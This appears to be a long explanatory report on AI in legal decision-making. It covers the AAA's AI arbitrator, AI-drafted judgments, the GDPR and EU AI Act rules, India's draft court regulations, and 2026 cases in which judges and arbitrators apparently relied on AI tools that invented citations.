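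EU citizens mentioned benefits least often and were the most concerned about losing human contact, such as when people consult a tool instead of talking to each other. This concern is close to the participation argument. US citizens and EU legal professionals worried more about bias and injustice, but Americans in general were also more hopeful that AI would make the law fairer and more accessible. Legal professionals in both places thought of uses inside law firms, and six of the 25 professionals in each place described AI managing cases, which no citizen mentioned.

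The risks and benefits the writers described also varied with the task. When AI managed cases, they mostly described better work and seldom mentioned a risk. When it decided disputes, they expected lower costs and faster results but rarely better decisions, and they also expected errors and biased rulings.

The study is useful for showing a range of hopes and fears, but not for measuring how common they are. The groups were small, the participants were not representative of their countries, and one researcher did the initial coding. Some writers may also have added an AI failure because a story needs something to go wrong. The researchers ran no statistical tests and present the differences as tendencies.

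They also question whether the EU's AI Act should treat certain judges' tools as high-risk but not the same technology when lawyers or citizens use it. The invented citations support this doubt, since most of the known harm has come from documents that parties and their lawyers filed.

### The AI arbitrator

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit founded in 1926, opened an "AI arbitrator" that drafts decisions in certain construction disputes. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) called it the first tool from a major arbitration institution that generates awards in actual disputes. The association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its construction awards, and it runs on OpenAI's models, according to Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*.

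The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) limited it at first to disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. Suppose an electrician claims $60,000 for extra wiring, and the builder replies that he never approved the work. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* sets out the procedure:

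1. The electrician and the builder each submit their arguments, evidence and legal sources.
2. The system summarises these submissions, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
3. It then writes an overview of the case, with a timeline, both sides' positions and the main issues. The parties can comment on it, and the human arbitrator sees their comments.
4. The system summarises the key issues for the arbitrator, who edits them.
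5. It analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis.
6. It drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews the draft, changes whatever she thinks necessary, and issues the final award.

The second step lets the parties point out mistakes in the summary before anyone decides the case, a chance that ordinary arbitration often lacks. If the summary leaves out an email in which the builder's site manager approved the wiring, the electrician can say so. With a human arbitrator, she might learn only from the award that he had overlooked the email. The step therefore helps meet one of Fuller's requirements, that a party's arguments reach the person who decides.

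But the parties don't see the analysis of the issues or the draft award. If the system includes the email in its summary but then gives it too little weight, the electrician can't object until the award is final. She also can't compare the draft with the award to see how much the arbitrator changed. That matters because, as Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports, a court in Canada has already set aside an award for overreliance on AI.

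In *Practical Exposure to AI*, Didia (2026), the association's chief technology officer, explained that her team had tested the system on completed cases before launch, using "human parity", not perfection, as the benchmark. Volokh likewise wanted to compare an AI judge with the average human one. However, a system that matches past awards will also reproduce any mistakes that arbitrators have made consistently, a problem D'Amato's computer would have had too.

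### Few parties want to go first

The American Arbitration Association advertises that its AI arbitrator makes cases 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published three weeks before the launch, attributed similar figures to "early testing", so they began as estimates rather than measurements from decided cases. In February 2026 the association predicted a larger gain in speed, with cases taking 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). That would make cases 40% to 50% faster if the ends of the two ranges correspond.

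These figures could not be checked against actual awards for at least the first four months. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had not issued its first award as of March 2026, partly because both parties must agree to use it. The same month, *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (Simson, 2026) found that lawyers were excited about the tool but many were reluctant to be the first to try it. A lawyer who recommends an untested procedure and then loses may have to explain that choice to her client.

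The association expanded the service anyway. In May it still accepted only construction disputes, but by December 2026 it also accepted commercial cases, again limited to two-party disputes decided on documents alone. The association still promotes the savings on its website without giving the number of cases the system has handled. Outsiders cannot judge how well the system works until the association publishes the number of awards, how often arbitrators changed the drafts and how often they changed the winner.

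The association also offers a Resolution Simulator, in which one party enters its account of a dispute and receives a non-binding prediction of the outcome. D'Amato had wanted both sides to be able to test their cases like this before trial. Because the simulator uses only one side's account, it may make a party who leaves out awkward facts overconfident. If Marsh forgot to mention that the carpet was two years old, he might see a prediction of £500 and refuse to settle for £300.

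### Drafts for judges

Some courts have tried similar tools for routine cases. The local court in Frankfurt, which has a major airport, receives thousands of claims each year from passengers whose flights were late or cancelled. The court and IBM developed Frauke, a program that picks out details such as the flight and the length of the delay, then suggests passages from earlier judgments for the judge to use. These claims suit such a tool because many raise the same few questions and the law sets fixed amounts of compensation. The judge still has to decide questions such as whether a storm excuses the airline.

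In 2023 Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which runs the country's courts, chose harder cases when it announced a system to draft criminal judgments. The system would cover drink-driving and cases against people who had helped fraudsters, for instance by handing over a bank account. The Judicial Yuan planned for judges to check and correct the drafts, but it postponed testing the system after criticism. D'Amato had thought criminal cases were the worst place to start. Drink-driving has practical advantages as a starting point because the cases are numerous and the evidence is often a breath test. But the judge must also choose a sentence, and a draft that proposes four months may influence a judge who would have chosen two on her own.

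Judges seem to distinguish between these kinds of help. In an interview study that Kieslich and colleagues cite, German judges welcomed automating routine tasks such as issuing orders but were more critical of software that calculates risk scores for people. Portuguese judges in another study feared that AI would remove the human element from decisions and weaken the legitimacy of their profession. These judges have an interest in protecting their work, but they also know which parts of it are routine.

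### Is consent enough?

The American Arbitration Association answers many objections by pointing out that its system is voluntary. At a Mayer Brown webinar in October 2025, one of its officials said that nobody could force a party to use it.

This answer is convincing for two businesses of similar size. A private arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement, so the argument that only public officials may bind citizens is weak here. If the electrician and the builder both have lawyers and prefer a cheaper award, the state has little reason to stop them. The law professor Amy Schmitz told Bloomberg Government that American arbitration law also favours enforcing such agreements on the parties' chosen terms. But she thought it questionable whether a court would enforce an award that no human had approved.

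The timing of the agreement matters. Quinn Emanuel notes that parties can agree to the AI arbitrator after a dispute arises or in advance, for instance in a contract. Two companies may negotiate such a clause, but a customer opening a phone account usually gets it in the standard terms and can only accept it or go without the phone. The association expects to extend its system to consumer and employment disputes, where advance arbitration clauses are common in the United States. Lawyers who represent workers already think employment arbitration favours employers.

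If Marsh's tenancy agreement had sent every deposit dispute to an AI arbitrator, Doyle would have signed it when she needed somewhere to live and had no dispute in mind. Her consent means more under the English deposit schemes, which ask for it after the dispute has begun. By then she knows how much money is involved, and she can refuse and go to court.

Even then, she may feel pressure to agree. If AI arbitration costs 35% less, the human procedure costs about 54% more (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54), and a party who is short of money may feel she has no choice. An arbitration provider could reduce this pressure by charging the same for both, but AI arbitration would then lose its main attraction.

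A party who agrees to arbitration also gives up most of her chance to appeal. American courts can overturn an award if the arbitrator exceeded her powers, committed misconduct or was biased, but they generally cannot review the arbitrator's reasoning. David Horton, another law professor, doubted that an invented citation in an award would be enough by itself to overturn it. A judge may catch an invented case in a lawyer's filing, but if an arbitrator misses one in an AI draft, there may be nobody above her who can correct it.

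Consent is an even weaker justification for using AI in court. The airline in a Frankfurt case did not choose to be there, and a defendant charged with drink-driving did not choose the court or its software. A court could ask for the defendant's permission, but someone in custody might accept an AI-drafted ruling only because it would come sooner. The judge's authority comes from public law, not from the defendant's permission, so a legislature would have to decide whether judges may use such drafts.

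Supporters of AI can reply that people don't choose their human judges either, and that companies already impose human arbitrators on their customers. This is a good reply to the claim that a lack of consent makes AI uniquely unfair. But it also means supporters can't rely on consent in these cases. Whether or not anyone signed an agreement, they have to show that the procedure is accurate, gives the parties a real hearing and leaves somebody answerable for the result.

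### Technology companies and the work of courts

Natali Helberger, a law scholar at the University of Amsterdam and one of the researchers behind the scenario study, is concerned about who provides these systems. AlgoSoc, the Dutch research programme she directs, summarises her article in *The rise of technology courts* (2025). She argues that technology companies are changing what people expect a court to be. Her examples include AI-powered judicial services, online dispute resolution and the Meta Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on its platforms.

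Helberger sees several changes at once. Websites replace court buildings, which affects courts' symbolic role as public institutions. A court applies the law of one country, while a company designs its product for customers worldwide. As people come to rely on commercial tools, judges and lawyers lose some of their standing as experts, and the state loses some of its monopoly on adjudication. According to Kieslich and colleagues, she also criticises the "rhetoric of urgency and inevitability" with which companies present technology as the only way to save the justice system. Efficiency then becomes the main measure of a court before the public can decide whether it should be.

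Her concern applies even if the software works well. If the AI arbitrator drafted excellent awards, more organisations would use it and become more dependent on the companies behind it. A human signature wouldn't remove this dependence, because the system chooses which issues to present to the arbitrator and how to analyse them, and OpenAI supplies the underlying model. If OpenAI replaced that model with one that interpreted contract deadlines more strictly, the drafts in many disputes could change even though no legislature or court had changed the law.

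People can also move easily between private arbitration and work with public courts. Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion* reports that Clio, an AI company for the legal profession, hired the association's president, Bridget McCormack, in September 2026 to run its business with courts. McCormack is a former chief justice of Michigan's Supreme Court. Her move can be seen as a sign of the takeover that Helberger fears, or as a way for Clio to learn from an experienced judge what courts need.

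Helberger's account may be too pessimistic. The slow start of the AI arbitrator shows that lawyers do not accept a tool just because its maker presents it as the future. The American Arbitration Association is a non-profit body, not a technology company, and it justifies its procedure in much the same terms as its critics would. In *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (2026), it attributes the legitimacy of the process to human judgment and argues that AI lacks a human arbitrator's professional responsibility. People were also dissatisfied with courts long before companies offered an alternative, as Christie was in the 1970s.

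Her concern is more serious where a court relies on a system it cannot inspect, like the COMPAS score in Eric Loomis's case. A court can avoid some of this problem by requiring access to the method, training data and test results as a condition of purchase, and by keeping the right to refuse updates. These conditions would give Doyle something to challenge if a program misread her tenancy agreement. They would also raise the price, and a court with a long backlog and a small budget may struggle to insist on them.

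## Laws and court rules that reserve decisions for people, 2018 to 2026

A court can write conditions into its contract with a software company, but a litigant usually cannot enforce a contract she did not sign, so she needs a law or court rule instead. Since 2018, legislators and judges have written rules that let people object to automated decisions, put safety duties on those who build and use AI, or forbid some uses.

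### A right to object to automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs how companies and public bodies use personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of a loan.

An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with her, if she explicitly agrees, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects her interests. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let her ask for a person to intervene, give her point of view and contest the result. Article 22 therefore rests mainly on the participation argument. It doesn't require a person to decide first, so software can send out the decision and a person might look at the file only if somebody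 complains.

The article covers only decisions that software makes alone, so an organisation might avoid it by splitting the work with another organisation. The EU Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused somebody a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but SCHUFA treated the weights in its formula as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied a number and its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, since a bank cannot explain a score that another company calculated.

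The court did not say how much reliance counts as strong. In the loan case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. Suppose an adjudicator in a deposit scheme receives a suggested award for each file and changes 2 in every 100. She could reach that rate by following the software blindly, or by checking every file and finding that the software is usually right.

In February 2025 the court added that a person can demand an understandable explanation of how an organisation used her data to reach the result. Giving her a formula is not enough. Eric Loomis wanted something similar when he objected to his secret COMPAS score. But even in the EU, he would have had to rely on a separate directive that governs personal data in criminal cases.

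### High-risk software under the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, works like a product-safety law, with duties for the companies that develop AI systems and the organisations that use them. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" uses, which the Act lists in Annex III. Point 8(a) of that annex covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

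A court may use a high-risk system that meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) mention bias, errors and opacity as risks that the classification should address, so these requirements rest mainly on the competence argument. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

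Under the draft guidelines, software is high-risk if it drafts judgments, even in small claims, or orders for payment of undisputed debts. A tool like Frankfurt's Frauke would also be high-risk as a whole, but a tool that only picked out the facts of each claim could be exempt. Software that transcribes hearings, removes names from judgments or tells visitors to a court's website about deadlines falls outside point 8(a).

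The exemption in Article 6(3) covers systems that pose no significant risk of harm because, for example, they perform a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a human assessment. The article's text, as reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, excludes any system that profiles people and requires a developer who relies on the exemption to document its assessment before selling the system.

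Developers assess their own products, so it matters how clear the boundary of the high-risk class is. The guidelines would exempt software that sorts incoming claims into categories such as contract and inheritance. Software that also recommends whether the court should admit a claim would be high-risk, even if court staff check every recommendation. This is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, which no longer applies once a person really makes the decision.

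Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design should also help her stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires a court that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Public bodies must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights (Marchetti, 2026, *European Union*).

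None of these articles expressly requires a person to decide every case. A court might argue that it had complied if a supervisor watched a thousand automated awards go through and could stop any of them. Recital 61 of the Act would rule this out, because it states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". It rests on the authority argument, since it keeps the decision with judges however good the software becomes. But recitals only explain a law's purpose and help judges interpret its articles. They do not create duties by themselves.

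A litigant who wanted a binding guarantee of a human judge would have to look elsewhere, for instance to her country's constitution. The European Convention on Human Rights, which dates from 1950, entitles her to "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law" but does not mention software. A government that wanted AI judges could argue that a tribunal of them is "established by law" if a statute creates it.

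The Act leaves even more questions open about decisions by officials. *The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law* points out that the Act has no chapter on public authorities. It doesn't directly settle what legal basis they need to automate a decision, how they should give reasons for an opaque system's result, or how a person should review that result before a court does. The Act may also not cover simple software, because its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. A formula like Robodebt's would probably fall outside the Act, though Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply.

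### Tools for parties, lawyers and mediators

Point 8(a) does not cover tools that parties and their lawyers use, because they do not act on the court's behalf. It would therefore not cover Hannah Doyle's chatbot or the ChatGPT research in *Mata v. Avianca*. It may cover AI that an expert uses for a report if the court appointed the expert, but not if a party did. The authority argument supports this distinction, since only the court's tools take part in exercising public power, but the competence argument supports it less, because an invented case can mislead a judge whoever put it in the file.

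Outside the courts, the classification depends on whether the outcome binds at least one of the parties, so AI that drafts arbitration awards is high-risk. AI that assists a mediator generally isn't, because the parties can refuse to settle. But the classification does not always reflect how much the software influences the parties. If Doyle sees a mediation program's prediction that she will probably lose £500 in court, she may accept a settlement that no adjudicator would have imposed.

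Other laws fill some of these gaps. According to the European Commission, a 2025 amendment to the EU's directive on consumer disputes requires dispute resolution bodies to tell the parties when automation affects a decision, and lets the parties request human review of the outcome. The amendment applies to simple software as well as AI. France had already gone further in 2019, when it barred online mediation and arbitration services from relying solely on automated processing of personal data.

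### When the AI Act's duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The delay affects the classification rules, Article 14 and the duties of courts that use these systems, but not the GDPR.

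Older systems get more time. If a court starts using a drafting tool in October 2027 and the developer makes no significant change to its design, both have until 2 August 2030 to comply. That deadline applies only to systems intended for public authorities, so a private arbitration body with an unchanged system has no deadline. Developers often replace the model behind a tool, so the deadline for many tools will depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

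Some judges already use AI for their decisions. De Werd, a judge at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, reported in *Presentation for AlgoSoc International conference* (2025) that Dutch judges and court staff opened ChatGPT 3,000 to 4,000 times a month on official devices, although the judiciary strongly discouraged it. In June 2024, a district judge asked ChatGPT about the lifespan of solar panels instead of consulting an expert.

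De Werd called this a high-risk use and said nobody had taken action over it. The legal position is less clear, because the Act classifies a system by the purpose its developer intends, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT for general use. Under Article 25, someone who uses a general system for a high-risk purpose can take on the developer's duties. It is hard to see how a judge with one question about solar panels could meet those duties.

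### Rules that courts wrote for themselves

The strictest court rules are still a proposal. The Supreme Court of India published its draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* for comment in June 2026. The rules would bind all courts in India, as well as tribunals and statutory commissions that decide cases. The Chief Justice of India and the chief justice of each High Court would choose when the rules take effect in their own courts. In July an association of Supreme Court advocates urged caution in using AI, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026). The Hindi news outlet Jagran (2026) still described the rules as a draft in late November.

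The Indian Supreme Court's draft regulations would allow AI for scheduling, transcription, translation, legal research and summaries, subject to approval and human checks. They would forbid any judgment, order or finding that rests on AI output alone. They would also ban scores that estimate whether a person will reoffend, flee or tell the truth, so a judge could not use a tool like COMPAS. No authority could relax these bans. Lawyers could use AI for pleadings and evidence if they told the court, according to Bar & Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations* (2026).

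Two of the four arguments are explicit in the text. It gives judges the exclusive authority to decide questions of law and fact, and it makes the official who uses AI solely accountable for the decision. That official could not excuse an obviously wrong decision by blaming a hallucination or a system nobody understands.

Parts of the draft conflict with one another. It requires officials to verify AI output before using it, but lets them skip the check if they write down their reasons. It also bans AI that nobody can explain wherever it may materially affect a person's rights, and it defines an explanation as an account of how the system arrived at its output. Language models cannot reliably give such an account. On a strict reading, a judge could not use one to summarise an important file, although the draft lists summaries among the permitted uses.

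Senior judges in England and Wales issued guidance on AI in December 2023 instead of banning it, and revised the guidance in 2025. The guidance, which is for judges, tribunal members and their staff, accepts AI for tasks such as summarising text and writing emails. It advises against using chatbots for legal analysis, or for research that the judge cannot check, and warns against typing confidential information into public tools. Judges remain personally responsible for whatever appears in their name.

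This approach rests almost entirely on the responsibility argument. Its weakness is that judges do not generally have to disclose their use of AI, and litigants cannot challenge a tool they do not know about. Parliament has also accepted that some cases need no judge. Under the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022, adults who plead guilty online to certain minor offences and agree to the procedure can be convicted and given a fixed penalty automatically.

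The United States has no general federal law on AI, as Kieslich and colleagues note, so its courts set their own rules. In July 2025 the Judicial Council of California, which makes rules for the state's courts, adopted Rule 10.430, under which any court that allows generative AI must have a policy that protects confidential information and requires users to take reasonable steps to check and correct the output. These requirements address the competence argument.

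But California's binding rule covers only court staff and judges' administrative work. Judges deciding cases have only a recommended standard to follow, perhaps out of respect for judicial independence. In the same month, the administrators of the federal courts issued interim guidance cautioning judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI.

### Principles from judges' organisations and UNESCO

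International bodies have published principles that litigants cannot enforce. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems in December 2018. Under its principle of "user control", judges should be able to check the court decisions and data an AI tool used to produce a result, and should not have to follow that result.

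In 2023 the Consultative Council of European Judges, a Council of Europe body made up of judges, went further in its Opinion No. 26. De Werd, who contributed to the opinion, quotes the line "Technology must not step into the realm of justice." According to De Werd, the opinion warns that a handful of companies decide how AI works and which risks are acceptable, which is a form of the authority argument. It also warns that judges may lose the ability to evaluate a case if they leave the reasoning to software. Requiring a human signature does little to prevent this loss, because signing drafts all day gives a judge no practice in evaluating cases.

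The Association of European Administrative Judges issued its Ljubljana statement in May 2025, supporting keeping human judges in charge. Its members review officials' decisions, so they would hear many of the appeals if a government automated those decisions badly. The statement does not bind courts or legislatures, because it comes from a professional association.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines on AI for courts and tribunals worldwide in December 2025. Their 15 principles include human oversight and accountability. In an earlier UNESCO survey of judges, prosecutors, lawyers and others in the justice system, 44% had used AI tools for their work, but only 9% said their organisation had given them guidelines or training.

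### The deposit dispute under these rules

Suppose that Doyle's flat is in an EU country and covered by a deposit scheme whose decisions bind both parties, and that the AI Act's duties already apply. For the last column, suppose instead that an Indian court hears the claim under the draft rules.

| What the software does | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act | India's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives Doyle information | Does not apply | Not high-risk | Allowed |
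| Drafts the award for a person to decide | Applies if the person relies on it too heavily | High-risk | Allowed as advice, with approval |
| Makes an award that stands unless a party asks for a review | Needs consent, a contract or a law | High-risk, and a person must be able to override it | Forbidden |
| Decides alone, with no review | Needs a law that protects the parties' interests | No express ban, but hard to reconcile with Article 14 | Forbidden |

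The rules differ most on the third row. The GDPR would let the scheme pay Marsh £300 on the software's award if he and Doyle had explicitly agreed to the procedure and could ask for a person to look at the file. India's draft would forbid the same award in court, even with their agreement. The parties may give up their own chance to take part, which the GDPR protects, but not the judge's authority, which the Indian draft protects.

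The rules are looser in England, where Doyle lives. The AI Act does not govern a purely English dispute, and the guidance for judges does not bind a scheme's adjudicators. Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but Parliament relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it tells the person, lets them respond, and gives them a way to get a human to intervene and to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

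The scheme could therefore let software make the £300 award, but it would have to keep a person, such as an adjudicator, available to Doyle. If she refused the scheme's service altogether, a county court judge would decide, and the judges' guidance would apply.

### The cost of waiting for a person

India has more than 56 million pending cases, according to the blogger rawveg's *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (2026). A ban on AI judgments preserves everyone's right to a human judge, but some people will wait years to use it. The European Convention promises an independent tribunal and a hearing "within a reasonable time" in the same sentence, and a court that takes ten years to decide a simple debt case fails to provide the timely hearing.

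Suppose a court receives 12,000 small claims a year and its judges can decide 10,000. After five years, 10,000 claims are waiting, and a new claimant has to wait about a year. If software decided 3,000 of the simplest claims each year, the court could handle 13,000, and the queue would shrink by 1,000 a year. D'Amato put the burden of proof on those who would forbid a machine to decide cases, and in this example a ban does some harm by making claimants wait longer.

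This objection is strongest for claims that nobody disputes. Read literally, India's draft would forbid an automatic order to pay a debt even if the debtor did not contest it. A judge who signs thousands of such orders slows the process and exercises very little judgment. The objection is harder to apply to bail because, although people in jail have the most urgent need for a quick decision, a wrong one also harms them the most.

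It also assumes that cases are waiting for a judge to decide them. They may be waiting for a witness, a police file or a translation, which an AI judge would need too. India's draft directs courts to look for AI tools that reduce delay, with a presumption in favour of adopting them. If scheduling, transcription and translation cause most of the delay, courts could use software for those tasks and shorten the queue without letting it decide cases. They would have to measure where cases are delayed to find out.

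Carnat argues that societies that want the benefits of automation in the justice system must weigh efficiency against a rigorous but pragmatic assessment of risk. One compromise would be to let parties who have waited six months agree to an automated award and keep the right to go to a judge afterwards. This would be consistent with the participation argument, because either party could refuse. But if a government saved money whenever people gave up waiting for a judge, it would have less reason to appoint more judges.

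## Whether human review keeps the decision human, 2022 to 2026

Most of these rules let software assist a judge or official as long as a person makes the final decision. The responsibility argument depends on the same condition, since a person can answer for a decision only if she made it, and her signature is weak evidence that she did. In 2026, courts in South Africa, Canada and the United States dealt with complaints that a judge or arbitrator had left a decision to an AI tool.

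### An acting judge cites a case that doesn't exist

A divorced father in Johannesburg wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge, a lawyer serving temporarily as a judge, ordered that the children stay at the private school. He then ruled that this order should apply while the father tried to appeal, and the father challenged that ruling before three judges.

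Shortly before the hearing, the father's lawyers gave the judges a list of 11 discrepancies in the ruling. The High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026) sets them out in a 12-row table. Some citations led to unrelated cases, and some quotations joined passages from different judgments. The acting judge had cited a nonexistent case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", in five paragraphs. Both sides agreed that the mother's barrister had not supplied the wrong references.

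All three judges dismissed the appeal, so the children stayed at their school. Two of them thought the ruling was correct and declined to discuss AI. The third, Ingrid Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote separately. She considered AI the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but did not find that the acting judge had used it, because nobody had yet heard his side. She wrote that she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to a fair hearing before a court if she could have concluded that "the true decision maker was a machine". Later courts don't have to follow this statement, because the appeal did not depend on it.

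Opperman dealt with the false authorities by applying the real law to the facts herself, and she reached the same result as the acting judge. She also sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers, so that it could investigate him. She noted that the easy response to an acting judge's misconduct, declining to reappoint him, puts no finding on record and doesn't protect his future clients.

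The Supreme Court of India had ruled more strictly earlier that month, in a judgment that Opperman quoted. It held that a decision based on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law" and that a court must set it aside, even if the precedents did not affect the result. Under this rule, the losing party does not have to prove who really made the decision. But in the Johannesburg case, it would have reopened the question of the children's school after three judges had agreed on the answer.

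### An award without a single real authority

In the Canadian case, a Quebec care home claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health body for places it had kept available over 23 months. In August 2025 an arbitrator rejected the claim because the home had given notice of the dispute too late. To support his reasoning, he cited an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award, none of which anyone could find.

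In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), Judge Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award because the parties had not received the procedure they had agreed to. They had chosen the arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to a decision from him. Quebec courts cannot annul an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong, and Sheehan accepted that the result itself might be lawful, since appeal judges had already upheld a similar notice requirement.

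Sheehan gave two further reasons why an arbitrator must not delegate the decision. First, people often discover that a first impression was wrong when they have to write out the reasons for it. Second, an old principle holds that "he who decides must hear". Barry Sookman's *AI ethics court overturns arbitration decision* (2026) explains that a litigant is truly heard only if the person who hears her also decides her case. Fuller's theory of adjudication requires the same.

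Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment of its kind. Sheehan limited the ruling, saying that an award might survive if the arbitrator had made only minimal use of AI or had used it on a minor issue.

His evidence of delegation was that every authority behind the arbitrator's reasoning was invented. That is good evidence that the arbitrator didn't check the tool's output, but weaker evidence that he let it make the decision. He had heard both sides for half a day, and may have made up his mind before asking a tool for sources to support his decision. Sheehan answered that proper checking might have changed the arbitrator's mind. A more worrying case is an arbitrator who lets a tool decide and then replaces every false citation, because he would leave no such evidence. As AI tools invent fewer cases, courts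 will find this kind of proof less often, even if delegation becomes more common.

### The test for human assistants

Judges and arbitrators relied on assistants long before AI, and courts already have a test for when that reliance is excessive. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) describes a South African case from his own time as a trainee lawyer. In 1999, he wrote the first draft of an arbitration award for Peter Reynolds, the partner he worked for. The losing company learned this from Reynolds's bill and argued that Reynolds had delegated the decision to Milo.

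South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award. The parties had agreed that an assistant would do substantive work, which could include writing a first draft under the arbitrator's direction. But an assistant may never take over the decision. The court said the question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

Reynolds passed partly because he told Milo what he thought of the dispute and how to write the award before Milo drafted it, and then restructured and edited the draft. An AI drafting tool, such as the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, can reverse that order. The human arbitrator can still exercise her own judgment, but she does so with a finished argument for one result already in front of her.

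A model's mistakes are also harder to notice than a clerk's. A clerk who misunderstands a precedent usually writes something an experienced lawyer finds odd. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge*, an article from the law firm where Milo is a partner, points out that a model's inventions look like ordinary law, so reading the draft critically doesn't expose them. The judge therefore has to look up each case to find them.

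The own-judgment test is the right one, but a litigant can seldom prove whether a judge met it. Webber Wentzel explains that South African judges deliberate in confidence and that courts presume judges keep their oath unless there is strong evidence to the contrary. The best evidence would be the drafts and the judge's exchanges with the tool, which litigants cannot see. In *FJL v TGO*, the father's lawyers found a dozen errors but could not establish how the errors had arisen.

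### Suing the judge

In the American case, T. Matthew Phillips tried to hold Judge Mari Parlade of Nevada personally liable. Yona's *No Can Sue* reports that Parlade had denied five of his motions in a family case because they lacked a required heading. Phillips said that he had included the heading, though not in capital letters, and that only a computer would have missed it. This is weak evidence that AI was used, because a hurried clerk or a judge strict about formatting could have made the same decision.

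On 12 August 2026 a federal judge, Gloria Navarro, dismissed the suit. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*, quotes her order. American judges are immune from civil suits over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. Phillips argued that a ruling made entirely by AI was not a judicial act. Navarro replied that issuing a ruling in a pending case is clearly a normal judicial function, so immunity applied. She did not decide whether Parlade had used AI, and Berman found nothing in the decision to support the allegation. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* adds that the order does not settle whether judges may use AI in this way.

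Judges need immunity because they could hardly do their work if every loser could sue them. But it weakens the responsibility argument. A human judge answers for her decisions through published reasons, appeals and professional discipline, but doesn't pay damages for her mistakes. A judge who delegated a whole decision could keep her immunity, and an appeal might not expose the delegation if the result was defensible.

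Few U.S. federal judges say they use AI to decide cases. According to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026), over 60% had used an AI tool for work at least once, most often for legal research, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that fewer than 5% of judges in the same survey used AI to inform or make decisions. But the judges were describing their own conduct, and a research tool can also influence a decision if it determines which precedents the judge reads.

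### How well do people check AI advice?

In 2022 the American scholar Ben Green published "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms", a study of 41 such policies. He concluded from earlier research that people generally cannot do the checking these policies expect of them. He also thought the policies could do harm by making a faulty system look safe and letting the agency and the software company avoid responsibility for its errors. Green wanted an agency to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting it, and to produce evidence that its planned oversight would work.

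A more recent experiment shows that review can work when the software makes its advice easy to check. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied claims by companies that buy old consumer debts. A court can grant a default judgment if the defendant does not respond, and in Los Angeles only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases respond. Court staff are therefore often the only people who check the claim. They receive up to 30,000 requests a year and spend about four minutes on each, although the average file is 55 pages long and they must verify more than a dozen legal requirements.

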